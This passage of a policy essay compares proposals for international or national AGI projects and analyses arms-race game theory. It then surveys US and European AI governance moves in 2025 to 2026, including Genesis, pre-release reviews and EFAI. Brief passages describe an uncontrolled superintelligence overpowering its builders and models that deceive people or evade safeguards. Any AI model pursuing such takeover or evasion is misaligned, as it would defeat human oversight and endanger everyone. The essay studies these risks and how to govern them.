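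MAGIC would aim for much stricter protection, with no internet connection, separate compartments for different teams, monitoring of the scientists' private lives, and prison for those who leaked secrets. Even researchers from member states would see only results that the consortium had vetted. Hausenloy and colleagues give a good reason for this secrecy. If the staff learned how to get the same abilities from a smaller and less opaque model, that would be safety research, but an outsider could apply the method to the largest models and make them far more capable. Publishing the safety work while keeping the weights secret would therefore fail as a compromise in some of the cases that matter most.

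Those who think an AGI project could be kept secret cite the Manhattan Project as evidence. It did stay hidden from the public, but Katzke and Futerman (2024) note in *The Manhattan Trap* that it leaked key information to the Soviet Union.

The designs differ in how much of CERN's model they keep. The open part of the European plan keeps much of it, since university researchers would share machines that none of their employers could afford and would publish their findings. MAGIC would keep the shared funding and international staff, but its daily work would resemble that of Los Alamos, with a committee in charge. Countries could also join its ban without being admitted to the most advanced research. CERN's members can read every result they pay for, but ordinary members of MAGIC would have to trust the few countries with people inside. The outer circle of Aschenbrenner's alliance would be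 in much the same position.

### Brakes for a national project

If secrecy is unavoidable anyway, a government might prefer to run the project alone. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the United States should do this, but asks what would make it less dangerous. She drew on interviews with specialists and proposes seven safeguards:

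- Technical staff report to the leadership on a schedule, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. Dissenters get legal protection.
- Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run at once, as any worker at a Toyota factory can stop the line. Longer halts need approval from higher up.
- Congress gives a civilian board of technical experts the power to refuse each major step, such as training a larger model or letting one do AI research.
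- One team audits the project's safety work, and a separate team estimates the risk of catastrophe.
- An intelligence office tracks foreign progress and plans for crises, including stolen weights, a threat of war and a coup from within.
- A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries are obeying a future treaty.
- The project decides in advance how much of its own research it will hand over to AI.

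The board would approve a step only after the technical team had made a safety case, a documented argument that the risk was acceptable. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet make a full safety case for systems much stronger than today's, so a project that obeyed these rules would have to pause, perhaps for a long time. She thinks the project should accept such a pause, but it is hard to see how the commission's program for "racing to and acquiring" AGI could accept one.

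Several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that exaggerated reports of German and Soviet work had made them less cautious than they should have been. They had accepted, for example, a small risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. She concludes that the intelligence office that estimates rivals' progress should be kept strictly apart from the people building AGI, who stand to gain if a rival looks threatening. She adds that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI before, and that although DeepSeek's R1 caused alarm in January 2025, later analysis suggested that existing trends could have predicted its performance.

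These are good rules, and most of them would also suit a company or an international laboratory, but they leave two gaps. First, the board judges only technical safety, and Hastings-Woodhouse sets aside the question of how to stop the people in charge from using AGI to take power, beyond planning for an attempt. Second, the board can order a halt, but a president who expects China to win the race during it will be under great pressure to overrule or replace the board. Whether a halt would last therefore depends on whether the race is real and whether anything could stop it.

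### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman grant the premises of the argument for racing to superintelligence, but argue that those premises are also reasons not to race.

The first premise is that superintelligence gives the state that builds it a decisive military advantage. This requires a gain in power large enough to defeat rivals' nuclear deterrent and sudden enough that they cannot match or interrupt it. The second premise is that governments are reasonably rational, understand what superintelligence would do, and put their own survival first. Racing is not worthwhile if the first premise is false, and rivals may not be racing at all if the second is false.

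If both premises hold, the first consequence is war. An American project would threaten China's survival, so China would have a motive to stop it before it finishes, by hacking or by striking data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman identify three ways this might be avoided. China might not have noticed what superintelligence means, but then the United States has no need to hurry. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely because it needs enormous data centres. Or China might hold back because it expects to win, but then the race is very close and the United States lacks the lead that was supposed to allow time for safety.

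Better security does not help here. The race gains America little if Chinese spies can steal the model weights, but stopping them would leave China with no option but force. A later paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

The next danger is losing control of the system. Katzke and Futerman give no probability for this, but they point out that an AI able to defeat the world's armies could also defeat the army of the country that built it. They also think the sudden jump in capability assumed in the first premise makes loss of control more likely, because methods for controlling one generation of AI might not work on a vastly stronger one that arrived soon afterwards. Racing also takes people and computing power away from work on controlling AI.

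Finally, even if the United States wins the race and the system obeys, the few officials or executives who command it would have the same advantage over other Americans that America had over China. They could stage a coup much more easily, and democracy would depend on their goodwill. A project built quickly and in secret would have given the public no chance to prevent this. Aschenbrenner wants to keep such power away from chief executives, but the argument applies to whoever holds it.

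The weakest step is the claim that there is no need to hurry if China is unaware. Aschenbrenner could reply that this is the best time to hurry, since a state can use its head start before the other side notices. But starting a large American project would itself alert China, and the commission has already publicly recommended one.

### When restraint pays

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing would be rational. In it, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence if it goes ahead, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally disastrous. A government that cares about survival will go ahead, even though it is risking everyone's life. The decision depends on how likely the other side is to hold back, as a small game shows.

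The numbers below are illustrative and are not taken from Katzke and Futerman. Their printed table rewards the state that holds back alone, which contradicts their text. Each cell gives the value of an outcome to one of two governments in the same position.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Holding back is better when 4*p* is greater than 1 + 2*p*, or when *p* is above one half. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Each side prefers mutual restraint and races only because it fears the other will.

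If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 1 + 4*p*, which is always one more than the 4*p* from not racing. Each government therefore races regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Levin and Maas described.

People who want to race are in effect claiming that the number is 5, because they believe the winner would control its system, avoid attack in the meantime, and remain a democracy. The three dangers in *The Manhattan Trap* are reasons to put it at 3 or lower. Nobody knows the number, since it depends on unsolved problems in controlling AI and on what frightened governments would do. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are also hopeful, arguing in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

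Even in a trust dilemma, each government needs some assurance that the other will hold back. Katzke and Futerman say this assurance need not be perfect, because the more valuable mutual restraint is, the less confidence it requires. If mutual restraint were worth 10 in the first table, a one-in-eight chance that the rival would hold back would be enough. But the required confidence also rises as the outcome of holding back alone gets worse, and by their own premises, being at a rival's mercy is one of the worst things that can happen to a state. If holding back alone were worth −10 and everything else stayed the same, a government would need to be about 92% sure of its rival.

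Much therefore depends on inspection. Katzke and Futerman draw on arms control research, which finds that treaties fail when checking them would expose too many other secrets. The technologies best suited to arms control are those that inspectors can tell apart from civilian ones and that a country has not yet integrated into its economy. AI in general meets neither condition, but they think a superintelligence project would meet both because it needs the very largest data centres. They admit that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips.

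Hastings-Woodhouse identifies a more immediate problem, which is that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace of whether the chips had done permitted or forbidden work, whereas nuclear inspectors can measure uranium enrichment. Chips that enforced the rules themselves might solve this. She reports one estimate that convincing prototypes would take about 18 months of concentrated effort, while RAND expected such mechanisms to need several years. On this evidence, governments could conceivably reach an agreement but could not yet rely on it.

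### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) does not rely on trust. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and all three advocate American strength, but they reject the commission's Manhattan Project. They picture the project as a desert compound, staffed partly by Chinese nationals, that satellites could easily watch and missiles could easily hit. They argue that China would not wait for it to succeed or to lose control of the AI it had built.

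"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the alternative "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Any state that sought AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage its projects, first by secretly corrupting training runs and in the extreme by bombing data centres. The paper argues that the great powers are already in this situation. It recommends that governments keep the situation stable by telling each other which actions would provoke which responses, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them.

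In the game, the threat of sabotage lowers the value of racing alone from 5 to below 4, which turns the prisoner's dilemma back into a trust dilemma without a treaty. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that this requires security in the main AGI projects to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival states to watch progress and interfere with it, which would be very hard to achieve. Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves want better protection of weights against rogue actors, and many of the measures that stop a criminal gang also hinder a foreign intelligence service. A rival that can no longer see a project's progress must either attack on suspicion or let the project finish. An intelligence explosion would make this worse, because the decisive progress could happen within months on chips that were already running.

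### A joint project without China

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang group a CERN for AI with the Manhattan Project, as a less popular way of seeking a monopoly. That description fits MAGIC, which is designed to be a monopoly, but not a laboratory that studies safety or medicine. Projects that exclude China may still face some of the objections to an American race.

A multinational project would still carry a danger of war if its members were trying to reach superintelligence first. A data centre that belonged to ten democracies would threaten China's deterrent as much as one that belonged to the United States, and China would have the same motive to sabotage it. This objection applies fully to Aschenbrenner's alliance, and it would also apply to Hassabis's laboratory if it took the final steps without China. Members that merged their efforts would stop racing one another, but the pressure to cut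 corners on safety would remain.

The argument about concentrated power is weaker against a multinational project, because a council on which several governments vote is harder for one leader to capture than a project that answers to a president. Outsiders would still have no vote, and Sastry and colleagues warn that nobody has agreed on how to govern such a body, which in the worst case could give a single oppressive government control of the technology.

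The objection about war mostly does not apply to the European plan, even though China is not a member, because nobody has a reason to bomb a laboratory with 200,000 chips and a safety research program. The objection would apply if the laboratory became a serious contender to build superintelligence.

Sastry and colleagues suggest that rivals could raise their contributions to a joint laboratory step by step, each matching the other. The more a country put in, the less likely it would be to have a secret project of the same size at home. Including China would therefore give a reassurance that no arrangement with China outside the laboratory offers. This reasoning was more convincing in 2024 than it is now, because American companies spend so much on AI that the United States could pay its full share of a laboratory on the European scale and go on racing.

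## What governments and laboratories did, November 2025 to December 2026

Between November 2025 and December 2026, the United States launched a national AI program that its president compared to the Manhattan Project, and seven European countries founded a joint AI laboratory. The American program does not aim to build AGI, and the European laboratory is too small to take Hassabis's "final steps". But the US government also began to influence when private companies could release their best models, which fits part of Aschenbrenner's forecast.

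### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that America was in a race for dominance in AI and needed a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* that members of his administration also compared its scale to that of the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The Department of Energy runs the mission, and its national laboratories grew out of the atomic bomb program.

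For the Genesis Mission, Trump told the Department of Energy to build a platform that joins its supercomputers to the government's scientific data, and to train AI models for particular sciences on it. AI agents would test hypotheses and automate parts of the research. The priority fields are manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information and semiconductors. The department said the mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science, in *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). Trump did not mention AGI in the order, and the mission could meet its goals with systems that are useless outside their own science. Better chips from the semiconductor research would help AI companies, but only indirectly.

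The budget is also small for a crash program. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). That averages about $18 million a project. Aschenbrenner put the Manhattan Project's peak at the equivalent of $100 billion a year. At that rate, $5 billion would have funded it for less than three weeks.

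Genesis is organised more like CERN than Los Alamos, since many of the scientists will work for universities and companies and share machines that none of them owns. But one government sets the program, vets the users and applies its secrecy and export rules to them. Trump asked officials to look for ways to collaborate with scientists abroad, but he did not offer any other country a say in running the mission.

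Genesis also does not carry out the commission's 2024 recommendation that Congress establish and fund a program to acquire AGI. Trump established Genesis by executive order, with a goal the commission did not ask for. He made much of the work "subject to available appropriations", so the mission depends on money from Congress. Both plans have been compared with the Manhattan Project, and both rely on private companies.

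### Washington and the companies

The American government intervened more directly with AI companies in 2026, beginning with an order that Trump signed on June 2. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) credits America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to burden the industry with regulation, but also sets up a way for officials to examine the most capable models before others can use them.

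The National Security Agency runs classified tests of how well a model can hack, and officials use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the scheme creates significant institutions even though participation is voluntary.

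In the same month, the administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight and without the company's agreement. Axios reported that Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. The freeze put pressure on other companies to accept voluntary reviews. OpenAI wanted to avoid the same treatment, so it agreed to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to the public in July, after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department.

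The freeze also alarmed America's allies. The European AI Forum's *EAIF newsletter* (2026) said the American directive restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's most advanced models, and argued that Europe's dependence on others for AI was "no longer theoretical". Aschenbrenner wants allied democracies to build superintelligence with the United States. It will be harder to persuade them to give up their own projects if Washington can cut off their access overnight.

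In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. The administration seems to use "Super Intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, not only for machines that surpass every human expert. On the website for *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House says the country is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and intends to win it, but it also describes Genesis as "SI-for-Science" and promises "SI literacy" to schoolchildren. Putting an intelligence chief in charge of the task force does suggest that Trump sees AI as a security matter, but a task force is much less than a crash program or a laboratory.

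The most intrusive request came in early December, when the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to the New York Times. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on December 5, they did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help people develop new attacks.

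The measures of June and July concerned who could use a finished model, whereas the NSA wanted to influence what the companies studied. There is a precedent from 1940, when American physicists agreed among themselves to hold back papers on nuclear fission, two years before the Army took over work on the atomic bomb. Scientists may therefore accept secrecy before a state project exists, but that doesn't mean a state project must come next.

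### Aschenbrenner's forecast so far

Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would start The Project by 2027 or 2028, so his forecast cannot have failed yet. He expected the leading companies to merge their AI work, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site and train models on computers under government control.

None of the measures above does either of the first two things. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google remain rivals with their own staff and their own models. The Genesis platform comes nearest to the third, since the Energy Department operates it and Trump wanted it to support large-scale training. But he set it up to serve many scientific projects, and the department may also use its industrial partners' computers.

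Aschenbrenner was more accurate about how Washington would come to take the danger seriously. He expected officials to ignore it until something frightened them, and then to move quickly. Axios reported in *AI godfathers converge on regulations* that the administration had taken a hands-off approach until the scare over Mythos, and that officials privately admitted this approach was no longer tenable. It also reported that fear of cyberattacks had driven both of that summer's interventions. Aschenbrenner's examples of what might frighten officials were biological weapons and Chinese spies, but the sequence was much as he described it.

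Aschenbrenner has so far been less accurate about what frightened officials would do. He thought regulation would be too slow and the state would have to take charge of development. Instead, the administration claimed a say over the release of models and left companies to build them. That may be enough to keep a dangerous hacking tool away from the public, but it does little about the two problems on which he rests most of his case. Spies can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and while officials hold up a release, the company's own leaders may be among the few people able to use the model.

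This may be a step towards The Project or a substitute for it. Classified tests and regular dealings with the laboratories could make it easier for officials to take the laboratories over. But if officials can already stop a release that worries them, they may decide that a takeover is unnecessary. The events of 2026 look more like improvised regulation than a takeover, and Aschenbrenner's deadline is still two years away.

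### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis wanted to replace this improvisation with a permanent institution. He told Axios that the treatment of Anthropic had been "a bit of a wake-up call". In July 2026 he set out his plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed that the United States create a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, funded by American brokers, that regulates them under federal supervision.

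The body would first decide which models belong to the frontier, using benchmarks that it would update as AI improved. Companies would share those models with it for up to 30 days before release. It would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that they deceive people or try to evade their safeguards. The laboratories would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Models below the frontier, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

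Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests were shown to work, any frontier model, open or closed and from any country, would have to pass them before being deployed in the American market. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier laboratories.

This body would not be a CERN for AGI, because its staff would examine what other people had built rather than do research like CERN's scientists. It would need expensive computers and first-rate researchers, as CERN does, but the companies would go on building AGI separately and competing to finish first. The United States would start and oversee the body, and industry would provide most of the money, whereas CERN's members share both the cost and the control. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award,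 computer science's highest prize. Other governments would have no vote, though he hoped the American framework would lead to shared international standards.

Hassabis does not mention CERN in the essay, but this is not evidence that he has abandoned the idea. He still writes about bringing "the best minds together" and using the most rigorous scientific methods, much as he did at Davos. A standards body could also come before a CERN for AGI, because it needs the agreement of only one government instead of several.

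The provision for a slowdown is the boldest part of the plan and the hardest to reconcile with his earlier views. In January he had said that a pause by the whole West would be useless unless the rest of the world joined in, but in July he proposed that an American body be able to coordinate one. Access to the American market would give the body some influence over foreign companies that wanted American customers, but not over a Chinese company that was content to sell at home or worked for its own government.

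A review before release also comes late, because an intelligence explosion would happen inside a company and could be well advanced before the company had anything to release. Only the slowdown provision applies at that stage. To use it well, the body would need to know what companies were training, and Hassabis does not explain how it would find out.

Hassabis's plan had unusually wide support. Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk all praised it publicly, Axios reported. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently published their own plans. Like Hassabis, they wanted outsiders to test frontier models and the United States to take the lead, but the three disagreed about who should have final authority. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, that could block releases from the day it opened. Altman preferred an American-led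 international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify both countries and companies. His plan gives other governments the largest role of the three, but neither his forum nor Hassabis's body would be a joint laboratory.

Critics suspected that the biggest companies would write rules that only they could afford to follow. The exemption for models below the frontier partly addresses this concern, but it would not help a start-up that reached the frontier and then faced a certification process designed for companies with large legal and security departments.

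Hassabis told Axios that the administration's response had been "very positive" and that he hoped to see the body working before the end of the year. That would be difficult, because the founders would have only a few months to raise substantial funds, recruit experts whom every AI company also wants, and agree on tests. The June order already provided for a scheme similar to the voluntary stage, but it ruled out using that scheme as a compulsory licence, so the later stage would need new legal authority.

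In August Hassabis moved from chief executive to chair of Google DeepMind. As chief executive he could perhaps have committed the laboratory to slowing down before its rivals did, though he had never promised to. That decision would now fall largely to other people at Google.

### A joint laboratory in Europe

Europe came closest to building a CERN for AI. On December 2, 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris with the European Commission. *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), from the French president's office, describes an open, non-profit laboratory for research that is too long-term for private investors and needs more computing power than universities have. Marcus made almost the same case in his 2017 article.

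The project seems to have begun under another name. In November 2025 France, Germany and the Commission announced a European Frontier AI Initiative (EFAI), also a public-private non-profit. By January 30 leading researchers backed it and it was due to launch in late March, according to *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026). If EFAI is the same project, it launched about eight months late. The plan predates the American freeze on Anthropic's models, so the freeze can't have inspired it, though the freeze gave the founders a better argument.

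The delay matters because frontier models keep getting more expensive to develop. *Frontier AI initiative*, from CFG, the center that drew up the European blueprint for a CERN for AI, estimates that the cost of developing one grows by a factor of 3.5 each year, which means it more than doubles in eight months. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

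EFAI is much smaller than the laboratory in that center's plans:

| | The center's European plan | EFAI at its launch |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | EU and close partners, including the UK, Switzerland and Canada | Seven EU countries and the European Commission |
| Money | €31.5 billion over three years | More than €1 billion to start |
| Computing | About 200,000 GB200 superchips | 100 million GPU hours a year for five years, on public machines |
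| Results | Open by default, with a guarded tier | Open science |

A GPU hour is one hour's use of one AI chip, so 100 million a year is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. If each chip performs like Nvidia's H100, at about 10^15 calculations a second, and stays 40% busy, as Berg and Ho assumed, a year's allowance would supply about 1.4 × 10^26 calculations. If the laboratory used the entire allowance to train one model, that would be about seven times what GPT-4 required, but only about a third of the largest training run known in July 2025. Newer chips would raise the total, but American companies have them too.

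EFAI therefore has little chance of reaching AGI first by making today's models larger. Its founders say they want to go beyond large language models. The Frontier AI Initiative's early priorities included AI for robots and "world models", systems that learn how their surroundings behave, according to MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*. This approach is a reasonable use of a small budget and is close to the "top-down" knowledge that Marcus thought the field was neglecting. It is also risky, because Marcus underestimated what companies could do with existing methods.

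Like CERN, EFAI pools resources that no member could easily assemble alone, and it intends to work in the open. Its funding is less like CERN's, because private partners have promised €800 million over five years. They include the American chip maker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the group that owns the Lidl supermarkets. The founders also hope the research will produce European start-ups. The private partners may reasonably expect something in return, so the laboratory will have to settle who owns its discoveries, a question CFG had already raised about similar shared projects.

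In October 2026, CERN itself made an agreement with Mistral, a French AI company, on a model for particle physics. The project applies AI to CERN's existing work and is unrelated to developing AGI through a joint international effort.

EFAI is an international laboratory, but it includes neither the United States nor China, whose rivalry makes Hassabis's proposal difficult. Its backers want to rely less on American and Chinese suppliers. Genesis is an American program, and Hassabis's standards body would be American-led. Under his rules, a Chinese company might have to pass the body's tests to sell a frontier model in the United States, but the Chinese government would have no vote on the tests.
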